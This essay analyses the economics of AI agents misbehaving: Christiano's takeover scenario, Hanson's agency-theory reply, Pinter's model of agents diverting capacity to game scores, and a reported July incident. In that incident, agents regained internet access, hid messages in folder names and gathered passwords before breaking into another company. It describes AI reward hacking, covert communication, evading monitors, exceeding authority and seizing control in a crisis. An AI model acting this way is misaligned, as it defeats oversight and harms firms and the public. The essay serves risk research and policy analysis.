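A firm that prevents its own AI agents from misbehaving makes a disaster shared by many firms slightly less likely, but it gets almost none of the benefit. Suppose 10,000 firms run agents whose misbehaviour contributes equally to a 1% annual chance of a failure that would cost each firm £100,000. A firm that stopped all misbehaviour by its own agents would reduce its own expected losses by about 10p a year and the other firms' by about £1,000 in total.

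Protection against a shared loss therefore has to come from somewhere else. Firms might provide it by accident while protecting themselves against their own losses, or a smaller failure might frighten governments and companies into acting together. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that this kind of warning may never come.

### How fixing small failures could hide a large one

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways people could lose control of an economy run by AI. In one, AI systems get better at raising whatever people can measure, such as profits or reported safety, while the things people actually care about get worse. The refund agent's pursuit of good reviews is a much smaller example of the same problem.

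The other argument concerns systems that seek influence, meaning money, access or power they can later use for their own aims. Each step in this argument needs a premise. The argument matters more here because one of its steps is ordinary good management by firms.

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Training produces some systems that seek influence. | Good performance wins influence, so these systems do well in training, and developers cannot tell them from the systems they wanted. |
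| While people can still shut them down, these systems do useful work. | The systems can recognise that misbehaving would cost them influence. |
| A few fail visibly, and firms fix them. | The fixes stop the behaviour but leave the aim behind it. |
| Few medium-sized failures occur, and society does not pay for expensive protection. | Small failures do not alarm people enough. |
| Society comes to depend on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. | Keeping people and older systems ready to take over costs too much. |
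| In a crisis, influence-seeking systems stop cooperating. | They now gain more by seizing resources than by working, and enough of them fail at about the same time. |

Christiano's examples of earlier failures include an automated company that takes the money and runs, and a law-enforcement system that starts seizing resources when people try to switch it off.

A system's behaviour could change suddenly even if society's dependence on AI grew slowly. Suppose continued cooperation is worth 1 unit of influence to a system, successful defiance is worth 10, and failed defiance is worth nothing. If people have a 99% chance of regaining control, defiance is worth 0.1 on average. At 95% it is worth 0.5, so the system cooperates in both cases. Below 90%, defiance is worth more than cooperation. As the chance fell from 99% to 91%, monitors would record no change in behaviour, and a firm that based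 its safety budget on past losses would see no reason to raise it.

Many systems would face roughly the same chance of being stopped, so they could all change their behaviour at about the same time without communicating. Each one that did so would make it harder for people to regain control of the rest. Christiano expects this to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because people would be least able to recover then.

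The premise about training is the most uncertain. Christiano does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems but finds it very plausible that it would by default. Many different aims would lead a system to seek influence, and few would match what its developer intended. But developers change their systems gradually, so a system might learn roughly the intended aim before it was capable enough to gain anything by pretending to have it. Christiano also accepts that any precise story of a catastrophe is very unlikely to come true as told.

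### What the economics of agency predicts

Economists have long studied what happens when a *principal*, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent it cannot monitor perfectly. The agent can often get more than it would need to be paid, and economists call the excess an *agency rent*. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson replied to Christiano that he knew of nothing in this large literature that predicts a catastrophe when agents become more capable.

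Hanson finds it plausible that losses grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If a retailer loses £10 of the £100 that its agent could produce, it might lose £20 of the £200 that a better agent could produce. It would then keep £180 instead of £90, and would be worse off only if it lost more than £110. Most economic models assume that agents reason perfectly, and the losses in them are typically modest. Hanson compares the situation to that of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubts that the child would be worse off choosing from cleverer ones.

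He also thought it was too early to work on the problem, just as the year 1000 would have been too early to worry about cars. That objection is much weaker now that companies run AI agents and can study how those agents fail.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined whether the economic literature could settle the disagreement and concluded that it mostly could not. When they asked Christiano, he said his story did not require unusually large agency rents. AI systems could collect ordinary rents for years, then do the damage with the influence they had built up. Similarly, a bodyguard who worked for a normal wage for years and then shot the employer would have collected little agency rent.

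The existing models also assume away much of what could make AI agents dangerous. In these models, the principal usually knows every action the agent could take, and courts enforce the contract. After a long search and conversations with specialists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They also warned that small changes in a model's assumptions can reverse its results, so a finding about human employees may not apply to AI.

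Hanson answered that people could dismiss any economic theory in this way, and that real employers are often unaware of what their employees might do. His argument gives good reason to doubt that AI agents will steadily take a larger share of what they produce, especially since companies can copy a good agent cheaply and make the copies compete. But it draws on cases where somebody can punish the agent, so it is much less reassuring about Christiano's last step, where nobody could.

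### Patches and causes

The early failures that worry Christiano give Rohin Shah reason for optimism, because he expects developers to learn from each one and make later systems safer. Both could be right about different kinds of repair. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* (2026) argues that fixing faults as they appear can work if developers use each fault to find the underlying problem, but that patching one symptom after another just lets the danger build up.

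Before the July break-in, OpenAI's staff first blocked one of the agents' routes to the internet and rebuilt the service that the agents had overloaded. The rebuild also happened to wipe the agents' message board. By 8 July, according to OpenAI, the agents had regained internet access by another route and built a new board by hiding messages in folder names. OpenAI looked for causes, such as training that rewarded cheating, only after the agents had broken into another company.

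A developer can have a financial reason to keep patching faults instead of removing their cause. Suppose it expects twenty more faults with the same cause, each costing it £20,000 in damage and £10,000 to patch. The total would be £600,000, while research that removed the cause would cost £1 million. The developer would choose the patches, even if the faults also did £2 million of damage to other people.

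The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents like this one systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, including the agents' motives. This would help show whether a repair changed an agent's aim or only blocked one way of pursuing it. Customers have little reason to pay more for the first kind of repair as long as both kinds stop the fault they complained about.

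### Whether the July break-in was the missing warning

OpenAI called the July break-in a "warning shot". At first this seems to count against Christiano's suggestion that society might get no medium-sized warnings, because the break-in did more damage than a chatbot's mistake about a refund and happened while people could still easily stop the agents. After the break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training.

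Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes two bipartisan bills proposed around that time. One would require AI developers to publish safety cases, report critical incidents and accept audits. The other would require them to be able to switch their systems off quickly. The essay says it is too soon to attribute either bill to the break-in.

However, Christiano's prediction that medium-sized warnings would be missing depended on firms doing well at stopping small failures, and OpenAI had not done well. AI systems had been cheating on tests for years, and OpenAI's staff had seen signs of this particular problem since May. If OpenAI's monitor for written reasoning had been running and staff had stopped the agents in time, there would have been no outside victim to announce a breach.

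In an analysis by the think tank CNAS (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research points out that companies feel more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than incidents they contain. The analysis also cites an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while". Better containment could therefore leave the public with fewer warnings, much as Christiano predicted.

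Fixing a fault deprives others of a warning only if the company keeps the fault secret. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and engaged in deception. METR collected the cases for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Small failures are therefore on record, although 44 short entries may do less to prompt a government to act than one dramatic break-in. A company gains from fixing a fault but usually gains little from publishing it, so the supply of warnings probably depends more on reporting laws and outside investigators than on the market.

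The break-in is weaker evidence about whether AI systems seek influence, because the agents were mostly trying to pass their test. OpenAI did find that some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered passwords and access that might be useful to the group, while others refused to take part. But the kind of system Christiano fears would have waited for a better moment, so an incident this visible is not evidence of whether such systems exist.

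The incident makes it less likely that society will reach the point of no return without warning. But it doesn't show that warnings will keep coming as companies improve their monitoring, or that companies have fixed the cause. According to researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

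### How wages and prices restrain agents

Christiano's argument leaves out prices. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, published a model in November 2026 that asks whether prices could keep AI agents working even if no firm tried to prevent a shared loss. In the basic version, events happen in this order:

1. Each firm has a fixed amount of AI capacity. Its agent splits this between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing software tests without writing software that does what the firm needs.
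2. Each firm hires workers to go with its useful AI capacity. The number of workers in the economy is fixed, so wages adjust until everyone has a job.
3. A common event may destroy part of every firm's output. The more capacity agents have diverted from useful work across the whole economy, the more likely this is.

The owner knows what the agent is after but cannot control how it splits the capacity. The agent gives weight both to the profit its firm expects to keep and to a score that it earns from the unauthorised task. It diverts capacity up to the point where

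*m*(*X*)Π*ₐ* = ψ/(*b*₀ + *b*)

On the left, Π*ₐ* is the profit that one more unit of useful capacity would add. *X* is total diversion in the economy, and *m*(*X*) is the share of profit that firms expect to keep after allowing for the common event. The right-hand side is what one more unit of diversion would add to the agent's score. It depends on the weight ψ that the agent gives the score and on the amount *b* that it already diverts, because each further unit adds less than the one before. The constant *b*₀ determines how quickly these gains shrink. The agent stops diverting when one more unit of capacity would add as much to expected profit as to its score.

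When agents divert capacity away from useful work, the useful work that remains becomes more valuable. Firms need fewer workers at the old wage, so wages fall, and lower wages make the remaining useful AI capacity more profitable. In one of Pinter's examples, halving useful capacity across the economy would lower output and wages by about 13% but raise the value of one more useful unit of capacity by about 74%. An agent that cares about profit at all would then have a stronger reason to return to useful work.

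The risk of a shared loss weakens this market pressure. Such a loss destroys income but does not change the agent's score. For example, a coding agent can pass a test today even if the firm loses its revenue tomorrow. Agents that expect a shared loss therefore give less weight to profit and divert more capacity away from it.

Market pressure of this kind changes an agent's behaviour but not its aims. If the agent gives its score only a small weight, it may divert nothing, because useful work is worth more. Such an agent would look aligned until conditions changed. The pressure also works only if the agent cares about profit, since an agent that cared only about its score would ignore wages and prices.

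### Two stable outcomes

Agents' expectations about one another can be self-fulfilling. Useful work is attractive when agents expect little diversion, because they then expect firms to keep most of their profits. If they expect a lot of diversion, profits seem likely to vanish, and pursuing the score looks more attractive than useful work. Pinter illustrates this with an extreme event that destroys 99% of output, in which case the same economy has two stable outcomes.

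| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Chance of the common event | 14% | 99% |
| Share of profit firms expect to keep | 86% | 2% |
| Output before any loss (100 = no diversion) | 99 | 66 |

There is also an unstable outcome between them, with about 35% of capacity diverted. If diversion did not affect the chance of the event, only one outcome would be possible.

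The economy can also move suddenly from one outcome to the other. In the same example, a low-diversion economy starts with agents that give their scores slightly too little weight to divert any capacity. As that weight rises by about a third, diversion climbs gradually to around 15% of capacity. If the weight rises any further, the low-diversion outcome disappears, and the only one left has about 90% of capacity diverted. This resembles Christiano's sudden breakdown, though no agent is plotting or waiting for its chance. It also gives a warning that his version lacks, because diversion rises before the jump and a firm could in principle measure it.

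Growing dependence on AI can reduce diversion in this model. When the share of tasks needing human workers falls from 65% to 55%, useful AI work becomes more profitable, and diversion falls from 11.4% of AI capacity to 6.6%. But Pinter holds the amount of AI capacity fixed in that comparison. Firms that automated more work would probably install more AI, which could cancel the improvement.

A common loss can even strengthen market pressure for a while. In another version, a loss of 20% of income leaves households with less to invest, so AI capacity is 20% smaller in the next period. Useful AI work becomes scarcer and more valuable, and the chance of another loss drops from about 4.9% to 3.0%, then climbs again as households rebuild. This recovery assumes that people still own the AI systems and can rebuild, which would not be true in Christiano's catastrophe.

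The model also bears on cases where one supplier's system decides how the agents at many firms use their capacity. Diversion would then lower the wages that all those firms pay, which gives the system a reason to divert more than separate agents would. It would also endanger the profits of all those firms at once, which gives the system a reason to divert less. Either effect can be larger, so concentration alone doesn't determine whether agents behave better or worse.

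### How much AI to install and how much to check

Pinter finds that firms in a one-industry economy tend to buy too much AI capacity. Each firm correctly expects its own agent to waste some of the new capacity. But the firm treats wages and the chance of a shared loss as fixed, even though both change when every firm expands.

When firms expand, they compete for the same workers and wages rise. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable, so agents divert more than any single firm had expected. The extra diversion makes a shared loss more likely, which harms everyone and leads agents to divert even more. In a numerical example, firms install 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best for people. A small cut in capacity by all firms would help, but no firm wants to cut alone.

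With two industries, companies in one of them can buy too little AI. If consumers want software and electronic devices together, device makers that install more AI produce more devices and make software relatively scarce. The price of software then rises, which draws software agents back to useful work. In Pinter's example, software agents divert 61% of their capacity and device agents only 0.25%, so extra AI in the device industry reduces total diversion slightly. The device makers pay for that AI, but the software industry gets this benefit.

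A tax on AI capacity can therefore help or harm, depending on which industry pays it. In the example, a small charge on software makers raises welfare and a charge on device makers lowers it. An equal charge on both raises welfare, as it did in all 27 combinations of agents' weights that Pinter tried. The case for more AI in the device industry disappears if buyers can easily replace one product with the other, because the price of software rises too little to discipline the software industry's agents. Pinter warns that a government would need precise measurements to set different rates for real industries.

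Firms can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn its score by cheating. In the model, verification lowers ψ, the weight on the score. Firms may buy too little or too much of it. A firm that checks its agent more closely gets more useful work at the current wage. When all firms do the same, they need more workers for the extra AI work, so wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the improvement. Without common risk, firms would buy slightly too much verification. With common risk, extra verification also protects other firms, and either effect can be larger.

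Moving money from AI capacity to verification avoids this problem. In another of Pinter's examples, firms install about 1.20 units of capacity, and their agents divert 0.44 of them, or 37%. If every firm buys 0.01 fewer units and spends the money on checking its agents, total diversion also falls by about 0.01 units. The firms lose almost no useful work, so wages hardly change, while the common loss becomes less likely. Pinter proves that a small shift of this kind raises welfare if firms have already chosen their most profitable mix of capacity and verification, agents are diverting some capacity, and the feedback from common risk is not too strong.

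A single firm would gain almost nothing from making this shift, because it has already balanced the two kinds of spending to suit itself. The extra benefit comes from the lower common risk, and nearly all of it goes to others. Firms would need an agreement, a tax or a regulation to make the shift together.

### What twelve AI assessments can settle

Pinter had no measurements of how much capacity real agents divert, and asked AI models for estimates instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each gave three assessments of an imaginary group of 10,000 software firms over one year. They estimated how much capacity agents would divert if there were no danger of a shared loss, how likely a loss of at least 5% of output would be if agents diverted a tenth of their capacity, and how much income people would keep if that loss happened.

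With the central estimates from each assessment, the model gives diversion of 1.0% to 6.6% of capacity and a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss in the year. None of the twelve cases has a second, high-diversion outcome. The expected loss (the chance of a loss times its size) is at most about 0.24% of income a year. Market pressure seems to hold comfortably at these values.

However, the low diversion came almost entirely from the AI models' direct estimates of it, and the feedback from common risk added at most 0.13 percentage points. The models also differed in what they counted as diversion. Some included cheating on a firm's own tests, while others counted actions that affect systems shared by many firms. Because AI models make many of the same mistakes, twelve answers that agree are much weaker evidence than twelve independent ones would be.

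The models' more pessimistic answers lead to very different results. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, one of which implies about a 68% chance of a common loss within the year and another about 83%. Pinter found that one combination of values, each within the range given as possible in a single GPT assessment, produces both a low- and a high-diversion outcome. No AI model had proposed that combination, and nobody knows how likely it is.

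The exercise also holds the agents' abilities fixed for a year, so it cannot show what happens as they become more capable. Pinter suggests measuring how much capacity real agents divert and how this changes with firms' reward rules and market prices. Companies could start by using their own logs to estimate how much of their agents' computing goes to cheating or unassigned tasks, though this would count only the diversion that their monitors can detect.
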